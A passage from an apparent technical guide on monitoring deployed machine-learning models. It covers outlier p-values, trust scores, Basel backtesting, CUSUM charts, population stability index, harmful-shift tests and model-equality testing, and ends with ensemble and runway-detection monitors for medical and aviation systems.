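The usual remedy is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are for ordinary cases. For a target of 10% and 10,000 outputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.1 / 10,000, and flags the k outputs with the smallest p-values. This requires a long record. With 999 past cases, no p-value can be smaller than 0.001, and the threshold reaches 0.001 only at k = 100, so the procedure flags either at least 100 outputs or none. The record would need 99,999 cases before the procedure could flag one extreme output by itself.

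The p-values also depend on one another, because they all come from the same record. If that record happens to contain few large deviations, every new output will look more unusual than it should. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, prove that a user can still control the false discovery rate, but only on average over the records they might have had. They also offer a method with a stronger guarantee, which holds for the particular record the user has.

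### Comparing with the nearest past cases

An answer such as "bleed" or "no bleed" is not a number, so there is no obvious deviation to rank. Another approach is to find similar past cases and check which answer was correct for them. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a number, the trust score, in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*.

Their method first removes from each class in the training data a fraction of the cases that are far from their neighbours, since these may be outliers. It then measures how far the new case is from the nearest remaining case of the predicted class, and from the nearest remaining case of any other class:

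trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Suppose the detector labels a scan "no bleed", and the scan is at a distance of 4 from the nearest past scan without a bleed and 2 from the nearest past scan with one. The trust score is 2 / 4 = 0.5, which is a reason to doubt the label. With the distances reversed, the score would be 2. The distances can be computed from the raw image, but Jiang and colleagues found that the score generally works better when they are computed from the outputs of a neural network's later layers.

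The paper compares the trust score with the classifier's own confidence, which for a neural network is the probability it assigns to its answer. Low trust scores identified errors more precisely than low confidence did on five benchmark datasets with relatively few measurements per case, using three types of classifier. On images the gain was small or absent, and the paper calls the outcome for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, "essentially a negative result". In a further test on handwritten digits, the advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate.

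Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a low enough score means the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier for the data. This doesn't guarantee that the output is an error, since the best possible classifier can also be wrong. Where it is often wrong, even a high score is weak evidence that an output is correct.

Later comparisons have mostly favoured plain confidence. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine scores, including the trust score, on six sets of medical images, and none consistently beat confidence. The trust score did well on some sets but much worse on kidney cells and on chest X-rays with suspected pneumonia, where the classes were poorly separated in the network's internal numbers. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) also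 found that no published method it tested beat confidence across a realistic range of failures. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier work and comes to a similar conclusion about elaborate scores in general.

Two recent studies tested simpler measures related to the trust score, with opposite results. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes and measured each new image's distance from the average of its predicted class. AUROC here measures how reliably a score ranks errors as more suspicious than correct answers. Confidence reached 0.923 and distance 0.822. Adding distance to two confidence measures lowered their joint result from 0.924 to 0.881. The 5,000 answers rated most trustworthy included 8 errors when ranked by confidence, 48 when ranked by distance, and 34 when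 ranked by all three measures combined. These results come from a single training run on one dataset, and Gogulapati suggests that a better distance measure might have improved them.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, studied CLIP, a model that labels an image by matching it to written class names. They took 16 example images from each class, averaged them using a separate image network, and measured how closely each new image resembled the average for its predicted class. Over ten datasets, the AUROC was 0.772 for this similarity alone, 0.822 for confidence alone, and 0.870 for the sum of the two.

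The two studies' results may differ because the stored examples added different amounts of information. CLIP assigned its labels without training on these datasets, so even 16 labelled images per class added something new, whereas Gogulapati's classifier had already learned from 45,000 labelled images of the same kind. Using a separate network also helped Dong and colleagues, whose combined score reached only 0.847 with CLIP's own image network.

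### A wrong answer of an ordinary size

All four tests can miss a wrong answer when its value is ordinary and the case looks familiar. Suppose a nurse swaps the labels on two blood samples. One patient had a potassium level of 4.0 mmol/L yesterday and now has a dangerous 6.5, but the tube labelled with her name contains someone else's blood, with a level of 4.2.

A reading of 4.2 is well within any plausibility limits. It is 5% above her previous value, and the Barcelona limits allow a rise of 22%. If 600 of 999 past changes were at least that large, the p-value is 0.601. A model that sorts results into "normal" and "dangerous" would classify this one as normal, and the nearest past cases would be normal too, so the trust score would be high. Her own blood would have shown a rise of more than 60%, which the delta check would have flagged.

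In the Barcelona data, the potassium limits missed 6 of the 12 mislabelled samples and the glucose limits missed 9. The creatinine limits caught 10, so a second measurement from the same tube can reveal a swap that the first does not. The head-scan detector may not produce a second measurement. If it misses a thin bleed and reports 0 ml, the result will not look unusual, because 0 ml is its most common output. Even a trust score may not help if it uses the detector's own internal numbers, because the bleed may not have affected them.

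## Testing a stream of outputs for change

One missed bleed may go unnoticed, but if a detector starts missing many, its errors add up and the share of scans it marks positive may fall. As true outcomes arrive, staff can compare the error rate with the rate expected of the model. If outcomes come late or never, staff can only compare recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones.

In radiology, people mostly check for change by hand. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States who had experience of AI or an interest in it. The most common method was to compare the AI's outputs retrospectively with radiologists' reports. Automated and statistical methods were much rarer. Banks, by contrast, have had a formal counting procedure since the 1990s.

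### Counting errors: the Basel backtest

Each day, a bank with a trading business uses a model to forecast a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. A day when the actual loss is larger than the forecast is an *exception*. The Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors, has banks count their exceptions every quarter over the latest twelve months, or about 250 trading days (*Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*, 1996). A correct model will produce 2.5 exceptions on average over that period.

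The actual number varies by chance. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%, and the chance of four or fewer is 89.2%. The Committee calls 0 to 4 exceptions the green zone, 5 to 9 the yellow zone, and 10 or more the red zone. The probabilities below come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the current version of the rules, which says "amber" instead of "yellow".

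| True share of days with an exception | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model therefore leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time, and a model whose forecast loss is exceeded three times as often as it should be stays in it 12.8% of the time. If daily results follow a bell curve, the second model's forecast loss is about a fifth too small, at 1.88 standard deviations instead of 2.33.

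A limit of seven exceptions would wrongly reject only 1.4% of correct models, but the model with the 3% rate would pass 37.5% of the time. The Committee concluded that no single limit keeps both errors low, so it uses a middle zone where the supervisor asks for more information before deciding.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because market turmoil can last for weeks and exceptions may cluster. If they do, a model with the right long-run exception rate would leave the green zone more often than the table indicates. Quarterly testing also gives a correct model several chances a year to leave the green zone by bad luck, although consecutive counts share nine months of data.

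The number of exceptions also depends on which profit or loss the bank uses. Its actual result includes fees and trades made during the day, which the model isn't designed to predict, and steady fee income can hide a loss forecast that is too low. Under the current guidance, banks count exceptions against both the actual result and the result they would have had with unchanged positions, then use the larger count.

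### A cumulative sum chart, step by step

The backtest gives an exception from eleven months ago the same weight as one from yesterday, so it can be slow to show a recent decline. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) keeps a running total of small excesses, which falls back toward zero when results return to normal.

Suppose staff confirm the true outcomes of 100 head scans a day. The detector's normal error rate is 5%, and they want to know quickly if it rises to 9%. They choose a reference value k halfway between, which is 7 errors a day. Each day they add the number of errors x to the running total S, subtract k, and reset the total to zero if it has become negative:

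S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − k)

| Day | Errors | Errors minus 7 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | +2 | 2 |
| 7 | 8 | +1 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | +3 | 6 |
| 9 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | +4 | 10 |

If staff investigate when the total goes above 5, they get a flag on day 8, or on day 10 if the limit is 8. A rule that judged each day separately, and flagged any daily count more than three standard deviations above 5, would have missed the whole episode because it needs 12 errors in one day.

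The higher limit is slower to flag a real change but gives far fewer false alarms. If errors are independent and the rate stays at 5%, a limit of 5 produces a false alarm about once every 230 days on average, and a limit of 8 about once every 1,800 days. After the rate jumps to 9%, a flag takes about 3.6 days on average with the lower limit and about 5 with the higher one. The longer delay means roughly six extra wrong readings for the hospital, which may be acceptable to avoid several pointless investigations over five years.

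The chart works best for the size of change it was designed for. If the error rate rises only to 6%, the total still tends to fall by 1 a day, and the chart may take a very long time to flag the change. A smaller k would make the chart more sensitive to this rise, but the limit would have to be higher to prevent extra false alarms.

### Looking every day without piling up false alarms

A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm if it runs for long enough, and so will an ordinary significance test repeated every day. Each repeated test reuses most of the data from the one before, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than with independent tests, but it still grows.

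*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm. The test first calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate from labelled cases collected before deployment. As new outcomes arrive, it recalculates a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment, using a formula that makes all these lower bounds likely to hold together. It raises a flag when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance the user chose in advance. For example, if the upper bound is 6% and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the test raises a flag when the lower bound exceeds 8%.

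This design ignores changes in the data that don't raise the error rate, and the outcomes can arrive in delayed batches. Its weakness is that it averages errors over every case since the first day, which makes it slow to detect a later change. Suppose a model has handled 10,000 cases with 5% errors and then jumps to 15%. It takes almost 4,300 more cases before the average reaches 8%, and longer before the test has enough evidence to raise a flag. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every point in time and raising a flag when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee, which then covers the average time until a false alarm instead of the chance that one ever happens.

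Another way to build such a test is as a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets each month that the model has got worse, at odds that make the money stay level or shrink on average if it has not. If the model has not got worse, the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often somebody checks.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses bets like this to separate two problems that a simple error count mixes up: predicting the wrong number of early mortgage repayments and ranking the loans wrongly. Xu's models predict which American homeowners will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the models predict too few early repayments. If the highest-scored loans are still the most likely to be repaid early, the bank only needs to raise all the predictions.

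The test takes the number of repayments as given and looks at which loans were repaid. Suppose one of two loans was repaid, and the model had given the first loan four times the odds of repayment of the second. If that ratio is right, the chance that the first loan was the one repaid is 4 in 5, whether repayments are rare or common that month. If the scores had become worthless, the chance would be 1 in 2. Which loans were repaid is therefore evidence about the scores, separate from the overall repayment rate.

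Xu tested this on a Freddie Mac dataset of 1.3 million loans, keeping January 2016 to August 2025 for the final test. Xu retrained one model every January and kept the other frozen. For both models, the test of the overall level raised a flag in January 2018, but the bet that the scores had become less informative never reached 20. A more sensitive rule, with a weaker guarantee, flagged a decline in the frozen model's scores in April 2018.

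Xu also examined monthly AUROC, a ranking measure that many monitoring teams follow. In simulations where the relationship between scores and repayments never changed, the variance of the retrained model's AUROC was still 78% of the real figure's variance in 2004–2015 and 70% in the final test period. The intervals are wide (57% to 100% and 48% to 100%), but a team that investigates every dip in AUROC is probably investigating a lot of noise.

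The guarantees depend on assumptions that real streams may violate. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) built a betting test from conformal p-values, which rank each new deviation among past ones, as in the checks on single outputs. They used it to monitor the errors of a system that continuously corrected forecasts of weather, traffic and electricity data. On artificial streams of independent scores, the test raised a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real streams, with no added faults, it raised alarms in all 135 runs. If its assumptions had held, it should have raised alarms in about 7 of those runs at most.

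The real data may have drifted, so some of these alarms could have been justified. But Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, and the test fired in 60 of 60 runs. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, 95 of which it shared with the next, so the errors were far from independent. The system was also changing itself during the run. The alarms did damage because they triggered an automatic correction. At one moment in the weather data, the error was 12 times that of the same system without the monitor.

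A head-scan detector that never retrains itself would avoid part of this problem, though repeat scans of the same patient are still related. Han and Qu recommend running the finished test on clean data and reporting how often it raises an alarm. This takes little work and is worth doing even when the test has a mathematical guarantee.

### Without outcomes: the population stability index

Lenders often compare recent outputs with older ones by calculating the *population stability index* (PSI). They sort the outputs into bins, take the share in each bin for both periods, and calculate

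PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model used to put 50% of applicants in the low-risk bin, 30% in the medium bin and 20% in the high-risk bin, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Bin | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
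| Medium risk | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The products add up to about 0.063. No bin lowers the total, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The same ten-point change adds more in the high-risk bin because it is larger relative to that bin's old share.

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little has changed, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and above 0.25 is a major change. These cut-offs don't correspond to any fixed chance of a false alarm. In this example, the result counts as stable even though the high-risk group has grown by half, which a lender would surely want to know.

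PSI also depends on the number of cases. When two samples come from the same population, the average PSI is roughly the number of bins minus one, multiplied by (1 / size of the old sample + 1 / size of the new sample). With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, that is 0.18, so the index usually exceeds 0.1 by chance alone. With 10,000 cases in each, the average is 0.0018, so a PSI of 0.02 would be strong evidence of a real change, even though it is well below the customary threshold of 0.1.

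The choice of bins changes the result too. If the lender merges the medium and high-risk bins, the shares go from 50/50 to 40/60 and the index drops to about 0.041. The index can't be calculated if a bin is empty. It is better to fix the bins in advance and find the cut-off by repeatedly comparing random samples from the historical record, each the size of a normal week.

### A shift without lost accuracy, and the reverse

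Podkopaev and Ramdas give a simple example of a harmless shift. Cases belong to two groups, which form clusters with centres four standard deviations apart. At first 70% of cases belong to the first group, and later only 30% do. A model that draws its boundary halfway between the clusters classifies about 97.7% of cases correctly in both periods, because it is equally accurate on both groups. The PSI of its outputs is about 0.61, far above the usual threshold for a major change.

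Accuracy can also fall sharply without any shift in the model's inputs or outputs. Suppose a mortgage model doesn't use the current interest rate and predicts that 1.5% of loans will be repaid early each month. Interest rates then fall, and 3% are repaid early. The loans on the books are the same, so the model produces the same scores and the PSI is zero, even though it now predicts only half of the early repayments. No test on the scores alone can detect this error, however large the sample, because only the relationship between the inputs and the outcomes has changed.

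### Tests that aim at harmful change

Newer methods try to ignore harmless shifts and flag those likely to make the model less accurate. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces one called Detectron, which tests whether other models can learn the same training data equally well and still disagree with the primary model on the new cases. If they easily can, the training data don't determine the right answers for those cases, and there is less reason to trust the primary model on them.

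Suppose there are 20 new cases whose true outcomes are unknown. Detectron trains another model of the same kind, which gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer on a training case and 1/21 for each new case where it contradicts the primary model. Contradicting the primary model on all 20 new cases earns less than one correct answer on a training case, so training favours keeping accuracy on the old data. Detectron then removes the contradicted cases and repeats the process on the rest, training up to five models in total. The final score is the share of new cases where at least one of these models contradicted the primary model.

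Some contradictions will occur even if nothing has changed. Detectron therefore repeats the process 100 times with unused cases from the original source, and flags the new data if their share of contradictions is higher than in 95% of these runs. A variant replaces the share of contradictions with entropy, which measures how widely the models' predictions are spread.

Each Detectron check needs the training data and a round of extra training. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) avoid both with disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring (D3M). During training, their network learns a range of plausible weights for its last layer instead of a single set. At each check, D3M draws many sets of weights from this range, measures how often each set contradicts the network's main answer, and takes the highest disagreement rate.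 It raises a flag if that rate is unusually high compared with the rates on held-out data.

The table shows how often each method detected a change that had made the primary model worse. The tests used heart disease records from other hospitals, a re-created set of small photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and slides of lymph node tissue from another hospital (Camelyon17).

| Data | New cases | Detectron, contradictions | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
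|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 24% | 45% | 38% |
| | 20 | 57% | 88% | 25% |
| | 50 | 82% | 100% | 69% |
| Photographs | 10 | 37% | 35% | 40% |
| | 20 | 54% | 56% | 45% |
| | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 97% | 97% | 89% |
| | 20 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| | 50 | 96% | 100% | 99% |

With ten tissue slides, Detectron detected the change in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best older method in the comparison. Detecting the subtler change in the photographs took more cases. D3M looks better here than it should, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed it a 10% false alarm rate, whereas the Detectron figures are for 5%. D3M's detection rate was also erratic. On the heart disease data, it fell when the sample grew from 10 to 20, and its standard deviation between training runs was 28 percentage points.

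These experiments contain only harmful changes, so they can't show whether a method ignores harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested that on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018 and checked it every six months after that. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the new data. Performance clearly dropped, and every method detected the change. D3M's advantage in these tests was therefore fewer false alarms.

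Both methods examine one batch at a time. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's continuous test for use when outcomes are unavailable. A second model estimates the primary model's error on each case, and the test tracks the share of cases with a high estimate.

These estimates are often poor, so the method subtracts the share of wrongly marked cases found during calibration on labelled data. If the second model marks 12% of new cases, and calibration showed that 2% of all cases were marked wrongly, the method estimates that at least 10% of the new cases have large errors. It then lowers this figure further to allow for chance. The test raises a flag once the result is above the calibration level.

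Amoukou and colleagues trained an income classifier for each US state on 2014 census data and applied each one to other states and later years. The test caught 48% of the shifts that increased the error, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the estimated errors caught 1% of these shifts. The team counted any increase in error as harmful, however small, so some of the shifts the test missed may have mattered little.

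None of the three methods can detect the mortgage problem above. The second model in the census test receives only the inputs, so its estimates stay the same if the same inputs start leading to different outcomes. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the inputs is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without true outcomes. A small regular sample of true outcomes is still necessary, even if it arrives late.

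### Has a hosted language model changed?

A company that builds a product on a hosted language model sees only the text it sends to the provider and the text it gets back. The provider may compress the model to save money, change its settings or move requests to different machines, and the company may learn of this only from complaints.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) checks whether an interface serves the same model as a reference copy by comparing the distributions of their answers. An auditor sends the same set of prompts to both, with the same settings, and collects several answers to each prompt. A language model usually gives a different answer every time, so individual answers prove little. The test therefore compares the two groups of answers using a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two texts are. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble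 answers from the other source, the two sources probably differ. The auditor can find out how large a gap in similarity chance would produce by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the gap.

A model can give an enormous number of different answers, but only a few words are likely at each position, so the test can work with fairly small samples. The paper applies the test to popular commercial interfaces and comes with a public dataset of one million answers from five models.

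An outside auditor can run a reference copy only if the developer has published the model. For a closed model, the customer can save a large set of answers on the first day and compare later answers with them. This can show whether the model has changed since the first day, but not whether it was the right model to begin with. To find out whether the answers have become worse, the customer also needs some tasks with known solutions.

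Providers can miss a decline in their own models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude models' answers worse in August and early September. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users complained, but Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

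The first stage would have been hard to detect. In an evaluation of 1,000 questions, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about eight. Even if the model got all eight wrong, its score would drop by less than one percentage point. If a model normally gets 80% right, its score on such a test has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from random variation. If the evaluation ran on separate, healthy servers, the fault would not affect the score at all.

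Running more questions reduces the noise slowly, because halving it takes four times as many questions. Recording which type of server produced each answer and comparing the types is more effective. The misdirected requests were a tiny share of the total, but they made up all the requests on the wrong servers.

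## Building a second model as a monitor

A record check will probably not catch a bleed that the first model missed, but a second model that examines the scan itself may. The number of errors such a monitor catches depends largely on what it has learned, and there are four common designs.

A *disagreement monitor* learns the same task as the primary model and flags cases where their answers differ. A *novelty monitor* learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags unfamiliar ones. An *error predictor* learns from the primary model's past right and wrong answers. A *written-policy monitor* is a language model that compares each output with a written description of unacceptable outputs.

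| Monitor | Training data | Output | Access to the primary model | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Inputs with true outcomes | Its own answer, or the share of several monitors that agree | Inputs and final answers | Makes the same mistake as the primary model |
| Novelty | Ordinary inputs, without true outcomes | A distance from the ordinary | Inputs, and in some versions the model's internal numbers | Passes wrong answers on familiar inputs and flags right ones on strange inputs |
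| Error predictor | The primary model's past answers, marked right or wrong | A probability that the answer is right | Inputs, answers and a record of past answers | Less reliable on kinds of case missing from that record |
| Written-policy | None beyond the language model's general training | A verdict, usually with a reason | Readable outputs, and inputs if the description refers to them | Misses whatever the description leaves out |

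### The Stanford ensemble

Hospitals buy head-scan detectors as closed products, so they can see only the scan that goes in and the answer that comes out. A disagreement monitor can work with just these two things. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built one at Stanford from five neural networks. The networks have different architectures, two from the ResNet family and three from the DenseNet family, but all five were trained on the same 18,370 scans from a public competition, 41% of which showed bleeding.

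Each network answers yes or no for a new scan. The agreement level is the percentage of the five networks that give the same answer as the primary model, so it can be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Fang and colleagues tested the monitors on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of them with bleeding. The primary model was a commercial detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

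| | Primary model right | Primary model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five monitors agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one monitor disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The detector was wrong on 592 scans. On 138 of those (23%), all five monitors gave the same wrong answer. No alarm threshold can catch these errors, because there was no disagreement to detect.

Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* summarises the journal version, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025, and reports these failures in 4% of cases. That figure is 138 of all 2,919 scans, rounded down. Most of the 2,919 scans contained no error for the monitors to catch, so 23% is more useful to anyone relying on the check.

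The preprint also divides each of the four results into positive and negative. The totals match the dataset only if these labels refer to the detector's answers, not the true outcomes. On that reading, 117 of the 138 joint misses were bleeds that the detector and all five monitors missed, and the other 21 were scans without bleeding that all six models marked positive. The team looked at the images and found that most of the 138 showed either an extremely faint bleed or something that strongly resembled blood.

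In a closer analysis of 281 scans, the size of the bleed influenced agreement more than any other factor when bleeding was present. Full agreement was therefore most common for large bleeds, which a radiologist is least likely to miss anyway.

### How the benefit changed with prevalence

If one dissenting monitor were enough for a flag, radiologists would have to review 1,302 of the 2,919 scans, including 848 that the detector had classified correctly. Fang and colleagues instead flagged a "bleeding" answer only if no more than two of the five monitors agreed with it, and a "no bleeding" answer only if all five disagreed. They then assumed that radiologists would correct every flagged error, and resampled the scans to represent groups of patients with different rates of bleeding.

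The relative gains below come from the preprint. The numbers of corrected errors are estimates based on those gains and the detector's error rates. The detector found 60% of bleeds and wrongly flagged 4% of scans without a bleed. The numbers of needless reviews are based on percentages in the preprint, which appear to be shares of all scans.

| Scans with bleeding | Detector's answer | Relative gain in accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 scans | Needless reviews per 1,000 scans |
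|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bleeding | 4.7% | about 8 | 8.9 |
| 15% | Bleeding | 11% | about 10 | 4.5 |
| 5% | Bleeding | 38% | about 11 | 1.4 |
| 30% | No bleeding | 3.4% | about 23 | 11 |
| 15% | No bleeding | 1.4% | about 12 | 13 |
| 5% | No bleeding | 0.41% | about 4 | 14 |

The monitors caught about a third of the detector's wrong "bleeding" answers at every prevalence, so the 38% gain doesn't mean that they work best when bleeding is rare. The gain was large because the detector itself is less reliable at low prevalence. When only 5% of scans show a bleed, more than half of its "bleeding" answers are wrong, and correcting a third of those errors makes a big difference to accuracy.

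For "no bleeding" answers, the monitors caught only about a fifth of the missed bleeds, again at every prevalence. Fang and colleagues conclude that these flags bring a net benefit only at 30%. They compare the percentage gain in accuracy with the percentage of needless reviews, which gives a missed bleed and an extra reading equal weight. At 5% prevalence, radiologists would re-read about 18 scans to find four missed bleeds, which many hospitals would probably accept.

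Error detection generally improved with each monitor added to the ensemble, up to four or five. More training scans also helped, but the benefit levelled off at about 10,000 scans according to the preprint, and at roughly a quarter of the dataset, or 4,600 scans, according to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026). At 5% prevalence, small networks trained on only 918 scans did better than large networks trained on all 18,370. According to the preprint, the large networks had adapted too closely to data in which 41% of scans showed bleeding.

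According to the 2026 policy brief, performance also differed by gender, age and race, so a hospital can't assume the overall detection rate applies to all its patients. No one outside the vendor knows whether the commercial detector was trained on the same competition scans as the monitors. If it was, the detector and monitors may make the same errors more often than models with separate training data would. The team could avoid this with a second, open-source detector by training it on one half of the competition scans and the monitors on the other.

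### Why an unusual input is not a wrong output

The Stanford monitors needed thousands of scans with known diagnoses. A novelty monitor doesn't need diagnoses because it learns only what ordinary scans look like. Its builders hope that the primary model makes most of its errors on inputs unlike its training data.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this hope by assuming a perfect novelty monitor. In one example, a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes labelled 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers doubled the brightness.

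Suppose the network receives 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 of the brightened ones. It will make about 63 errors on the first group and 196 on the second. The perfect novelty monitor flags every brightened photograph and no others, so it catches 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%. It misses the other 63 and also flags 804 correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues repeated the exercise for 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks. Some sets showed kinds of object the network had never learned to name, so every answer on them had to be wrong. In most tests with these sets, the perfect novelty monitor still missed more than 7% of all errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The monitor missed a larger share when the images were blurred, pixelated or brighter, or when someone had altered them to fool the network.

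These percentages depend on how many unfamiliar images the researchers mixed in. In a hospital where nearly all scans are ordinary, most of the detector's errors could be on ordinary scans, and a novelty monitor would miss nearly all of those.

The team also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the test. A monitor that was good at recognising unfamiliar images was not necessarily good at catching errors. One easy improvement was to teach the monitor what is normal using only the training images that the primary model got right. For one type of monitor, this raised the average detection rate from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of its flags were still for real errors.

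### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of monitor for a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Each monitor can reject a picture or the model's answer.

- The *operating-conditions monitor* checks whether the aircraft is in a position for which engineers designed the model. For instance, it must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and tilted no more than 10 degrees to either side. This monitor applies fixed rules to position and angle data, which on a real aircraft would come from sensors such as GPS.
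- The *unfamiliar-data monitor* is a simple novelty monitor. It measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are), and rejects the picture if any of these is extreme compared with the training pictures.
- The *likely-error monitor* examines numbers that the model computes just before its answer. The team collected these numbers from correct detections in the training data, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of values in each group. The monitor rejects an answer whose numbers fit none of the groups.

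The model learned from 6,410 computer-generated pictures of 22 runways, and the team tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. A predicted rectangle counted as correct only if its overlap with the true one was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. A missed runway or a false detection made the whole picture count as wrong. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of pictures.

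The study uses three measures, each a share of all pictures. *Safety gain* is the share the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. *Residual hazard* is the share the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts (the joint misses). *Availability cost* is the share the model gets right and the monitor rejects. The last two columns follow from these figures.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detection rate | Errors among rejected pictures |
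|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | – |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar data | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 21% |
| Likely error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 38% |
| Operating conditions + unfamiliar data | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 21% |
| Operating conditions + likely error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 27% |
| Unfamiliar data + likely error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 26% |
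| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 24% |

About 20% of the model's answers were errors, so a monitor that rejected pictures at random would have about the same share of errors among its rejections. The share was 22% for the operating-conditions monitor and 21% for the unfamiliar-data monitor, so neither was much better than chance at finding errors on these pictures. The likely-error monitor caught about as many errors as either of the others while rejecting fewer than half as many correct answers.

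Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 39% of the correct answers. The combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But random rejection would add up in much the same way. The operating-conditions and unfamiliar-data monitors together caught 37% of the errors, while two monitors that rejected pictures at random at the same rates would catch about 36%.

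The model was wrong on 17.7% of the pictures that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% when it ran without them. That is a small improvement for a system that has to discard two pictures in five. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that these monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical systems.

The operating-conditions monitor is also justified because the model isn't guaranteed to work outside the conditions it was designed for, and because engineers can verify a few fixed rules much more easily than a neural network.

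### Fog, blur and noise

The team next damaged the test pictures in five ways, at three levels of severity, without changing the position data. The table shows the results for the middle level, converted into detection and false-alarm rates.

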